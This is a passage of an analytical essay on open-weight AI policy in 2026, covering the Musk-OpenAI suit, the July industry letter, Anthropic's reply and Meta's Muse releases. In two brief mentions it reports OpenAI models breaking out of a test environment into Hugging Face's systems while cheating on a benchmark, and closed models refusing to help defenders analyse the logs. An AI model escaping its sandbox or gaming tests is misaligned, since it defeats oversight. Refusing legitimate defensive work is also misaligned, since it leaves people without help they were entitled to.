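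One of Musk's older complaints about openness may have hurt his case. In September 2020, after OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, he posted that this seemed "like the opposite of open". Microsoft's lawyer used the post to argue that Musk had known about the alleged wrong for too long to sue over it, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk said that Altman had reassured him after the post.

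On 18 May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, dismissing his claims. His lawyer announced an appeal, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a commitment to openness, so the verdict neither supports nor refutes that accusation. xAI's record, which OpenAI cited, doesn't refute it either, because a competitor that keeps its own models closed can still be right about what OpenAI promised.

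### What delayed release costs and what it gives

A developer gives up little income if it waits to release a model's weights until it has a successor. By then, most paying customers have moved to the new model, and the rest can often find a free one just as good as the old. Suppose the invented company with the large paid business waits until its old model earns $100 million a year instead of $2 billion, and a release would cost it 30% of that income instead of 60%. If the other costs of a release have dropped from $100 million to $20 million, the total cost is $50 million instead of $1.3 billion. The benefits have also shrunk, because fewer developers want an old model, but they need to be worth only $50 million to cover the cost, so the company could adopt this policy even if it didn't care about openness.

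Competitors can still learn from an old model's design if its successors share it, which might be one reason xAI has not released Grok 3's weights. Preparing the files and documentation for a release also takes engineers away from new work.

A delayed release is less useful when the field moves quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. xAI opened Grok 2 a year after launching it, when developers could already choose newer models such as Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2. Grok 2 is also demanding to run, with weights that take up about 500 gigabytes and need eight data-centre chips. Its Hugging Face page has shown 7,813 downloads in a month and only seven fine-tuned versions, and has listed no company hosting the model.

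An old model can still be useful to researchers, who can study how a chatbot that many people used on X behaved and repeat their experiments after xAI has retired it from its own service. Waiting to release a model can also give a developer time to watch for misuse, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Musk's rule, however, bases the timing on whether the next version is ready and doesn't require any such check.

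Musk's rule of opening only older models is weaker than what he demanded of OpenAI. He wanted the court to make OpenAI open its technology when GPT-4 was its best model, but under his own rule it could have kept GPT-4 closed and released GPT-3.5. Opening only old models lets outsiders examine them but leaves the strongest technology with the company, so it does little about the concentration of power that Musk and OpenAI's other founders had warned against. OpenAI has not met even this weaker standard, since it has never released the weights of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

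Delayed release could be a serious commitment if a company set a fixed date for every model, such as twelve months after launch, and published the licence in advance. Customers could then plan around it, and anyone could check whether the company had kept its word. Musk's promise instead depended on his own judgment of when a new version was "fully out", and xAI missed the date he gave for Grok 3.

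## The July 2026 industry letter on open weights

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. More than 270 had signed it by 3 August. One was xAI's owner, SpaceX, which was over five months late in releasing the weights of Grok 3. OpenAI, Google and Meta also signed, although all three kept their best models closed. Anthropic, which has always kept its Claude models closed, did not sign.

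### A possible ban on Chinese models

Officials in the Trump administration had disagreed about Chinese open-weight models for about a year before the letter. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation stopped both plans, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). In June 2026 the administration also held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, although an interagency panel had approved the step. It wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds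 off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

The argument resumed when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He did not explain how the government had reached that conclusion, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. Moonshot denied the accusation, and GZERO Media reported that several AI researchers doubted it was technically plausible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems. He also threatened sanctions and Entity List designations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026).

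### What the signatories argued

The signatories avoided the immediate dispute. They did not mention China or Moonshot and appealed to American competitiveness instead, as Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. The text, first published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose successors wrote software that now supports most of the internet. Zuckerberg had made a similar comparison in his 2024 letter.

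The signatories made three economic arguments. The first was that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. The second was that open weights create competition among model developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. The third was that they give customers control, because a company that holds the weights can keep its data private and does not depend on a single supplier.

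The fourth argument was about safety. The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers cannot control a model after releasing it and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders needed models as capable as their attackers' and that outsiders who could examine a model would find and fix more of its flaws. They also warned that a few closed models would become single points of failure.

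A security breach that same month gave them some support. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The incident shows that defenders may need a model whose owner cannot block their requests.

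Attackers can benefit from the same freedom. In a November report, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party described breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Public reports indicated that the attacker had used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The committees also wrote that anyone could strip the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu, another Chinese developer, for a few thousand dollars of computing. These cases do not show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, and the letter's signatories offered no measurements of this.

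### What they asked for, and what they said about distillation

The signatories asked policymakers to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Granting the first request would probably also increase sales for Nvidia and the cloud companies. The signatories did not define "premature", so a company could support a later restriction without contradicting the letter.

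They also defended distillation as a common way to improve and test models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, called this the one surprising point in the letter. The defence was relevant because a government that treated all distillation as theft could restrict many open models, including independently developed ones. Advocates of open models raised that concern in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

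The signatories wrote that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raised legitimate concerns, and called for targeted legal and commercial measures against them. Kratsios had made nearly the same distinction two days earlier, praising legitimate distillation and condemning large-scale covert copying. OpenAI could therefore sign the letter even though it had warned against distillation. People disagreed about whether Moonshot had acted illegitimately, which the signatories did not address.

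### Who signed and what they sell

The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, apparently in that order. PPC Land (2026) reported 77 signatories around 27 July. Willison counted 235 on 2 August, and Amazon had joined by then. The copy on the website of Microsoft, one of the two lead signatories, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 on 3 August.

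| Company | When it signed | What it mainly sells | Likely effect of good free models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | First 25 | Chips and computing equipment | More buyers for its chips |
| Microsoft | First 25 | Cloud computing and software | More models to host, cheaper ones to use in its products |
| Meta | First 25 | Advertising and, since July, API access | Less dependence on rivals, but more competition for its API |
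| Replit | First 25 | Programming tools that use other companies' models | Lower costs |
| OpenAI | Following weekend | Access to closed models | Pressure on its prices |
| Google | Following weekend | Advertising, cloud computing and access to Gemini | More models to host, but pressure on Gemini's prices |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Access to closed models | Pressure on its prices |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share the letter. Three days earlier, he was open about his company's interest when he told Axios that good AI from anywhere leads to more use and that "you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*, 2026). In January, he had said that open models produced one in four AI-generated tokens (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, 2026).

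Nvidia's support for openness does not extend to everything it makes. One of the site's readers challenged Huang to open Nvidia's own software, accusing the company of using it to lock out rival chipmakers. Opening that software could help AMD and Intel sell chips in Nvidia's place, whereas opening models mainly puts pressure on other companies' prices.

Microsoft led the organising of the letter, according to Willison. It can earn money from hosting open models, even if it must pay developers such as Moonshot a share. But it had also invested heavily in OpenAI, and free models push down OpenAI's prices. Microsoft's support suggests it expected to gain more in cloud and software sales from cheaper models than it would lose on that investment. It may also have wanted to rely less on one supplier, a benefit the signatories promised to customers in general.

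Application companies had the simplest motive, which was to keep model prices down. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, said Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which he thought everyone in the business would welcome (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). The House committees had requested documents from DoorDash, another signatory, and two other companies about their use of Chinese models.

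Meta signed the letter sixteen days after it opened its API for Muse Spark 1.1, whose weights it kept private. Tom's Hardware wrote that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model and that the model developers among them all published weights already. Meta had published Llama's weights, but Tom's Hardware overlooked Muse Spark, Meta's newer and better model. Meta still had reasons to oppose restrictions on open models. It had said it would release open versions of Muse, and restrictions might have left it competing with two entrenched closed developers. Meta signed before Zuckerberg explained its release policy again in an August essay.

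Axios observed that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. This pattern fits the first signatories well but fits OpenAI less well, since OpenAI signed the letter and Anthropic, which sells much the same thing, did not.

### OpenAI's mixed signals

A week before the letter, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, argued against a world dominated by open models. In a 17 July post that cloudmagazin (2026) quoted, he called them "inherently decelerationist". He reasoned that if anyone can soon download a model as good as the best closed one, developers cannot earn back the billions they spend on training, and investors will stop funding the next advance. He thought one probable outcome was that the state would provide AI as public infrastructure. He called this "full AI communism" and a "dystopian hellscape", according to BuzzMachine's *AI Communism*.

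The first part of Ball's argument is sound but incomplete, because companies such as Nvidia and Moonshot have found other reasons to pay for open models. Whether they would spend as much on training as OpenAI does is unknown. If they would, Ball is wrong to present closed models and state-funded ones as the only options.

Before joining OpenAI, Ball had helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, which encouraged open releases. He now predicted that the government would discourage the use of Chinese models by creating regulatory risk, and called this "their best strategy". David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, asked whether he was advocating regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. Ball replied that he was not presenting the strategy as a good idea, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

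Other people at OpenAI were more favourable. On 22 July Axios quoted a spokesperson as saying that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness". The spokesperson wanted a national framework for evaluating new models, but OpenAI had not explained how it would apply to open ones. The next day Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" and that the company believed in access. Forlini, who was there, understood Brockman to oppose a ban, though he did not say so outright. OpenAI signed the letter within days.

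Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal said in a PBS NewsHour interview (Bennett and Hudgins) that leaders at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic had warned about Chinese models and wanted a level playing field. The New York Times later reported that both companies had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

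Ball may have been speaking only for himself. When his team started a blog in August, Ball (2026) wrote in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that its posts gave their authors' views, not OpenAI's positions. In any case, OpenAI could consistently oppose a ban and support rules that would slow its Chinese competitors. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared letting the government decide which models companies may offer. It had worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, a few weeks after the government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Signing may also have helped repair relations after Ball's argument with Sacks, and it did not require OpenAI to release anything.

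### Anthropic's reply

Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on the company's website on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American developers from competition but would not stop criminals or hostile governments.

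Amodei's greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. This danger did not depend on whether such a government published the weights. He also feared that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and thought open models might carry a higher risk.

He proposed tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, could be exempt.

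He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But he disputed their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Dwarkesh Patel had put a similar objection to Zuckerberg in 2024. The signatories discussed cyberattacks but not biology, and did not answer this objection.

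Someone can oppose a ban on open weights as a category and still support rules that would stop the strongest open models. A model that passes mandatory testing as a closed service might fail if its weights were available for download. Amodei thought research on new training methods might reduce this problem, and he wanted the question settled by testing rather than decided in advance. If those methods fail, his policy could have much the same effect as a ban on the most capable open models, though it would apply to both American and Chinese developers.

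Amodei's denial may be consistent with the reports of lobbying, because export controls and action against distillation would restrict Chinese developers without banning open weights. Axios also quoted a source close to the administration as saying that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. The source did not name the labs, so the remark does not show that Amodei's denial was false.

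### What Anthropic's constancy can show

Anthropic has had strong commercial reasons to keep its models closed. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, and its customers kept paying premium prices, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its stated fear of misuse also favours withholding the weights, so either motive alone would have led it to do the same.

Amodei calls harmless open models a public good, and at least one early Claude model is presumably weaker than what people can already download. Releasing it would add little risk and lose Anthropic few sales. Anthropic has not done so, which suggests that danger is not its only reason for keeping its models closed, though the design of an old model may still be worth protecting.

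Anthropic has accepted losses for its principles on other issues. The Pentagon blacklisted it in February 2026 after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. This makes it more plausible that Amodei means what he says about safety, but it does not show what Anthropic would do if safety and profit conflicted on open weights.

### What Washington did

Senior administration officials debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to a New York Times account summarised by The Decoder. After an outcry from technology companies, they backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. In early August the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing closed models before release. The White House stated that the framework did not restrict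 open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), but it left the question of Chinese models unresolved.

The letter was probably not the only reason. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta had also lobbied in private, and Xi Jinping was due to visit in September. The administration had already avoided a confrontation with Beijing over the Entity List in June, before anyone had signed the letter. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the administration had neither imposed a general ban nor blacklisted a Chinese developer for distillation. In November it chose a measure closer to Amodei's proposals, restricting China's remote access to advanced American chips, according to KSL's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

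### What a signature commits a company to

The signatories addressed all their requests to policymakers. They promised no model releases and set no standard for their own conduct, such as a share of models to publish or a deadline for opening old ones. Google could therefore sign and keep Gemini closed, and OpenAI, which had released gpt-oss a year earlier, could sign and still withhold the weights of GPT-6 that autumn.

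Signing makes it more awkward for a company to call publicly for a ban on open weights later, because critics could quote its own words against it. This is a weak constraint, and the letter's vague wording about "premature" restrictions makes it weaker. The list of signatories also does not show who practises openness. Ai2, which releases even its training data, does not appear on Microsoft's copy.

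In November the House committees found that the United States still lacked an open-weight model that could compete with Chinese ones at the price and performance customers wanted. OpenAI and Google had both signed a call for American leadership in open weights and were among the companies best able to supply such a model.

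## Meta's partial return to open weights in 2026

Meta was among the first companies to sign the July letter, and within three months it had published the weights of two new models. Mark Zuckerberg announced the return to open weights on 10 August 2026 in a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, and Meta released a small open model called Muse Glimmer the same day. On 15 October Meta released a much larger open model, Muse Spark Open. The same week it launched its best model, Muse Wonder, but kept the weights private.

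### Zuckerberg's case against concentrated power

Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would be dangerous mainly if a few people, companies or governments controlled it, or if it answered to nobody. He told Axios that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people discuss.

He made the case with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, a superintelligent hacker available to only one person would leave almost no computer system safe, but people would use it to repair their systems if everyone had one. He concluded that safety would come from many AIs with different owners keeping one another in check. He did not think a single benevolent superintelligence was possible, because people want incompatible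 things.

The lawyer example works because a trial has two sides and a good lawyer is equally useful to both. Biology may be different, as Dwarkesh Patel had objected in 2024, and Zuckerberg now answered that objection more fully. He wrote that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely had, perhaps because there was little money in it. He wanted governments to control dangerous materials and approve new cures faster, and said developers should adjust their strategy if harmful cases began to appear. A change in strategy would come too late for weights that people had already downloaded.

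The argument also supports wide access to AI more clearly than it supports open weights. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would spread its technology by, among other things, making it easy to use, keeping it free or cheap, and building enough computing capacity for everyone. Meta could do all of that with a closed service and keep control of the model. He wrote that the most dangerous course would be for leading developers to train powerful models and keep "them for themselves", but a company that sells access to a closed model is not doing that. He discussed open source separately, as one more force against centralisation.

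### Distillation and the board

Zuckerberg defended distillation more broadly than the signatories of the July letter, who had made an exception for unlawful copying. He wanted to protect "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe" and mentioned no exception. He argued that American developers face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and that the United States cannot lead in open models while this continues. He opposed restrictions on foreign open models but supported export controls on chips.

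This set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It also suited Meta's position that August, because Meta was still behind both companies and probably had more to gain from learning from their models than they did from Meta's.

Zuckerberg promised only that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", and attributed the pause to a reorganisation by saying that Meta Superintelligence Labs was now "up and running". A year earlier, he had given safety, the size of the models and the risk of helping competitors as reasons for holding some back.

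Zuckerberg also announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check whether each release met them. Until then, Meta had left approval to Alexandr Wang or a director who supports him. The board's review adds a check by people who do not build the models, though Zuckerberg's majority of the votes lets him choose the directors. The review covers only safety, so under the arrangement he described, the directors have no part in a decision to withhold a safe model for commercial reasons.

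### What changed from the earlier letters

In August 2026, Zuckerberg again argued, as he had in the 2024 letter, that concentrated AI is dangerous and that wide use makes software more secure. He now had an example for the security argument, because Hugging Face had used open models to deal with the July break-in.

By 2026, most of Mark Zuckerberg's commercial case for openness had disappeared. In 2024 he had written that Meta did not sell access to models, that it needed a standard others would build on, and that releasing one model would not give away much of an advantage. In 2026 he planned to charge people who wanted more computing power, at prices set by a continuous auction. He also wrote that AI companies copy one another within months and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was arguing for American leadership over China, but the same reasoning gives Meta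 a motive to keep its newest model to itself for a while.

Mark Zuckerberg's 2025 letter warned that Meta must be careful about what it chose to open source. That warning did not reappear, while the defence of distillation and the board's new role were added.

Critics focused on Meta's motives. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* described the future Zuckerberg imagined as good mainly for Meta. The technology consultant Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, called the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy".

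The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* included two more detailed replies. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed that shared access to open AI helps people protect things like voting systems. But he thought that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI that Meta had designed, even if it was fully open. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, pointed out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable, and called for governments to bring about a pause. Having more open developers could address Lane's objection but not Aguirre's, which applies to building superintelligence at all, whoever holds the weights.

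### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta designed Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). It released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, with none of the conditions it had attached to Llama. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* argued that this cost Meta almost nothing, because it would not have sold much access to a model of that size when Qwen, Mistral's models and Google's Gemma were available. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* suggested that Meta had noticed businesses wanted control of their models as the cost of running AI surged.

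The same day, Meta said it would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, its main model at the time, within weeks. It did so a little over nine weeks later. By then Meta had moved on to Muse Spark 1.3, which it launched in early September without saying whether it would open that model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time. It accepts text, images, video and audio, and Meta built it mainly for coding and long, multi-step tasks. The released version is 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Despite Zuckerberg's earlier worry about size, it is about twice as big as Llama 4 Maverick. Meta advertised that people could run it at home on two linked Apple desktop computers, though each would need to be the 512-gigabyte version. In *Muse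 Spark Open* (2026), Digital Matters expected most teams to try the model through a hosting company first.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) claims the lead only among American open-weight models, and Meta's own test results show why. Riley (2026) reports several of them in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. On JobBench, which tests AI agents, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8, about twice as much as the American open models Inkling (31.1) and Nemotron 3 Ultra (27.2). On the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, it scored 76.4, behind the Chinese models Qwen3.8, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which led with 85. It beat all three with a score of 89.2 on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can identify which of 220 software tools a task requires.

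Outside rankings put Muse Spark Open in a similar place. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) used the Artificial Analysis index to place it near DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both released by mid-August. He thought that Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Without those two models, he wrote, more than 20 Chinese models would have been better than the best Western one. Three weeks later, Moonshot published the weights of the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap has probably widened again.

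Meta can still gain from an open model that is not the best. Lambert has found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and quality, even when the Chinese models are released first.

### The Muse licence

Meta wrote a new licence for Muse Spark Open. Developers may adapt the model and build it into their own software for free. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta if its gross revenue has passed $20 million over 12 months, according to Riley. (Lambert gives the limit as $20 million a month, but Riley's figure matches the clause that Moonshot wrote for Kimi K3.)

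| | Llama | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a separate agreement | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users | Nobody | Hosting companies with gross revenue above $20 million in 12 months |
| Must products display the model's name? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does Meta prohibit some uses? | Yes | No | Yes, including military and critical infrastructure |

The two limits affect different companies. A large social network can put Muse Spark Open in its app for free if it displays the label, while a small hosting company may now need a contract. The new clause is therefore much better suited to collecting a share of resale revenue, which Zuckerberg had said was the purpose of the Llama limit. It also protects Meta's API business, which didn't exist in 2024, because anyone who hosts Muse Spark Open is selling a closely related model. Meta named seven hosting companies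 at launch but did not disclose what, if anything, they pay.

Lambert welcomed the model but disliked the licence, which he thought contained nearly every restriction he had criticised in open models. The conditions also apply to the model's outputs, so developers who train other models on them can't be sure of their legal position. This is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's principle that people may learn from anything they can observe. Lambert expected many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations, but he still called a complicated licence an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back.

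Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) connected the release with the exemptions for open-source models in the EU's AI Act. Muse Glimmer may well qualify for them, but Muse Spark Open probably does not, because its licence restricts who may sell access to the model and how it may be used.

### Why Meta kept Muse Wonder closed

Muse Wonder brought Meta level with most of its leading rivals. Lambert ranked it behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on standard tests and about equal to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, Forlini (2026) thought the model's arrival ended any hope that the leading companies would agree to slow down, since Zuckerberg wanted to go faster. According to Constantin (2026) in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, Meta did not say at launch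 whether it would publish the weights.

Wang soon told Bloomberg, according to Kitson, that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. He expected open models to dominate the industry eventually and wanted the United States to be at the centre of their development. He also expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and thought that was good, whereas in 2025 Zuckerberg had worried about helping competitors.

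Meta's safety rules could in principle explain the split. They require safeguards that bring a model's risk down to moderate or lower, and a closed service keeps filters that a downloaded model loses. Meta reported that Muse Spark Open had met its framework's thresholds for release after extra safety training to make up for the missing filters. Wonder might not have met them without its filters.

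But Meta has not cited a test result as its reason for withholding Wonder. Wang described a practice of holding back the most advanced models, which would keep Meta's best model closed whatever the tests found. According to Axios, he already expected this in April, six months before Wonder came out.

Muse Spark's history is another reason to doubt that the thresholds determined whether Meta released the weights. Meta had treated the first two versions as potentially high-risk, yet it released the weights of version 1.2. Extra safety training may explain the change, but users can undo that training, so it is important to know whether Meta tested a retrained version, as OpenAI had with gpt-oss. Meta's announcement mentions no such test and promises a full evaluation report later. The model card recommends that users add their own guardrails.

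Commercial interest explains both decisions more simply. Anyone could already download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, so Meta had few sales to lose by opening Muse Spark 1.2, which was weaker than either and about two months old. Wonder was better than any free model, and companies might pay well for it. Opening it would also have ended the kind of two-month advantage that Zuckerberg had called incredibly valuable. Safety considerations favored the same decisions, since releasing Muse Spark 1.2 added less to what people could already do than releasing Wonder would have.

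When Meta announced Muse Spark Open, it wrote that "we want everyone to have access to the best models". Meta provides access to Wonder through its own services. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published the weights of Wonder or Muse Spark 1.3, or promised a successor to Muse Spark Open. Developers who build on Muse Spark Open are in much the same position as those who built on Llama in 2024.

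## How well self-interest explains the changes

Meta opened its models, closed them and partly reopened them within about three years, and each step suited its business at the time. A common explanation for such changes is that developers open their models when they are behind and close them when they are ahead. To test this explanation, we need a measure of how far ahead or behind each developer was.

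### How far open models trail closed ones

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI calculated the delay for each day by finding the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the earlier best model. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average delay of three months for the period since 2023.

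Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured individual models on a different index. He counted the days between the public release of a model's weights and the earlier date when a commercially available closed model first reached the same score. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek's R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and its delay had grown to 93 days. The best American open model was Ergo, which Amazon had released two days earlier. It was 175 days behind.

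These figures probably understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that closed developers do not always release their best models. Unreleased models matter for arguments about safety and concentrated power, but they have little effect on what a company can charge, because customers can't buy them.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "standing" describes the developer's position when it made the decision, and the delays in days are Raschka's.

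| Developer | Date | Change | Standing | Main income | Reason given | Exception reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2019–2023 | Closed | Ahead | Donations, then investors and API | Misuse, later also competition | Yes, in private emails and the 2018 charter |
| Meta | 2023–2024 | Opened | Llama 3.1 71 days behind | Advertising | Safety, shared power, cheaper development | Yes, for safety and for business |
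| Mistral | Dec 2023–Feb 2024 | Closed its best models | Ahead of most free models | Investors, API | Few chips | Yes, it had planned proprietary models |
| xAI | 2024–2025 | Opened two old models | Newer versions out or imminent | Subscriptions, investors | Musk's rule on old versions | Yes, for current models |
| Baidu | Feb–June 2025 | Opened | Chatbot behind two Chinese rivals | Advertising, cloud | Adoption | None found |
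| Moonshot | By July 2025 | Opened | Closed model had drawn little interest | Investors, API | Adoption | None found |
| OpenAI | Aug 2025 | Opened two smaller models | Ahead with closed models | Subscriptions, API | Alternative to Chinese models | Yes, a risk threshold |
| Mistral | Dec 2025 | Reopened its best model | Good free Chinese models available | Investors, business customers | Customers' independence | Yes, as before |
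| Meta | Apr 2026 | Closed | Just behind closed leaders, ahead of free models | Advertising | None for this model | Yes, as before |
| Alibaba | Aug 2026 | Opened a Max model | Second among open models | Online retail, cloud | Adoption of earlier models | None found |
| Meta | Oct 2026 | Opened one model, kept its best | Best model near the top, open one behind Chinese rivals | Advertising | Shared power, competition with China | Yes, safety criteria |
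| Alibaba | Nov 2026 | Closed the next Max model | Behind Kimi K3.1 in coding | Online retail, cloud | None found | Had promised only "developer-friendly sizes" |
| Amazon | Dec 2026 | Released an open model | 175 days behind | Online retail, cloud | Customers' control | None found |
| DeepSeek | Throughout | Stayed open | R1 130 days behind, but ahead of other free models | Hedge fund, later API and investors | Culture, hiring, faster progress | None until December 2026 |
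| Ai2 | Throughout | Stayed open | Well behind | Donations, grants | Science | None found |
| Anthropic | Throughout | Stayed closed | Ahead | API, subscriptions | Misuse | Not applicable |

### Opening when behind, closing when ahead

The simple claim fits OpenAI's closure, Baidu's reversal, both of Mistral's changes, Alibaba's release in August and Amazon's release of Ergo. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo scored 65.4 on a private set of tasks from its own businesses, above every open model it tested but below GPT-6 Astra (80.8) and Claude Opus 5.5 (85.3). Amazon can also profit from the free model as a complement to products it sells. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that the fastest version runs on Amazon's own chips.

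OpenAI was ahead of its rivals when it released gpt-oss in August 2025, so the company's competitive position does not explain the release. The model's own position explains it better. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, against 150.0 for GPT-5 and 145.8 for a Qwen3 model whose weights Alibaba had released eleven days earlier. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but OpenAI clearly was not releasing a model with a large lead. Meta did much the same in October 2026, when it released a model weaker than the best open-weight models and kept Muse Wonder closed.

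A better version of the claim is therefore that developers publish a model when good free substitutes exist and sell access to anything better. This still doesn't explain some releases or some decisions to keep models closed. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro were the best free models when they came out, so by this reasoning their developers should have kept them closed. xAI still has not published the weights of Grok 3, which is long out of date. Alibaba has repeatedly charged for models with no clear lead. On 20 April 2026 it launched Qwen3.6-Max-Preview as a closed model, and on the same day Moonshot published Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI scores them at 150.2 and 151.6, a difference too small to show which is better.

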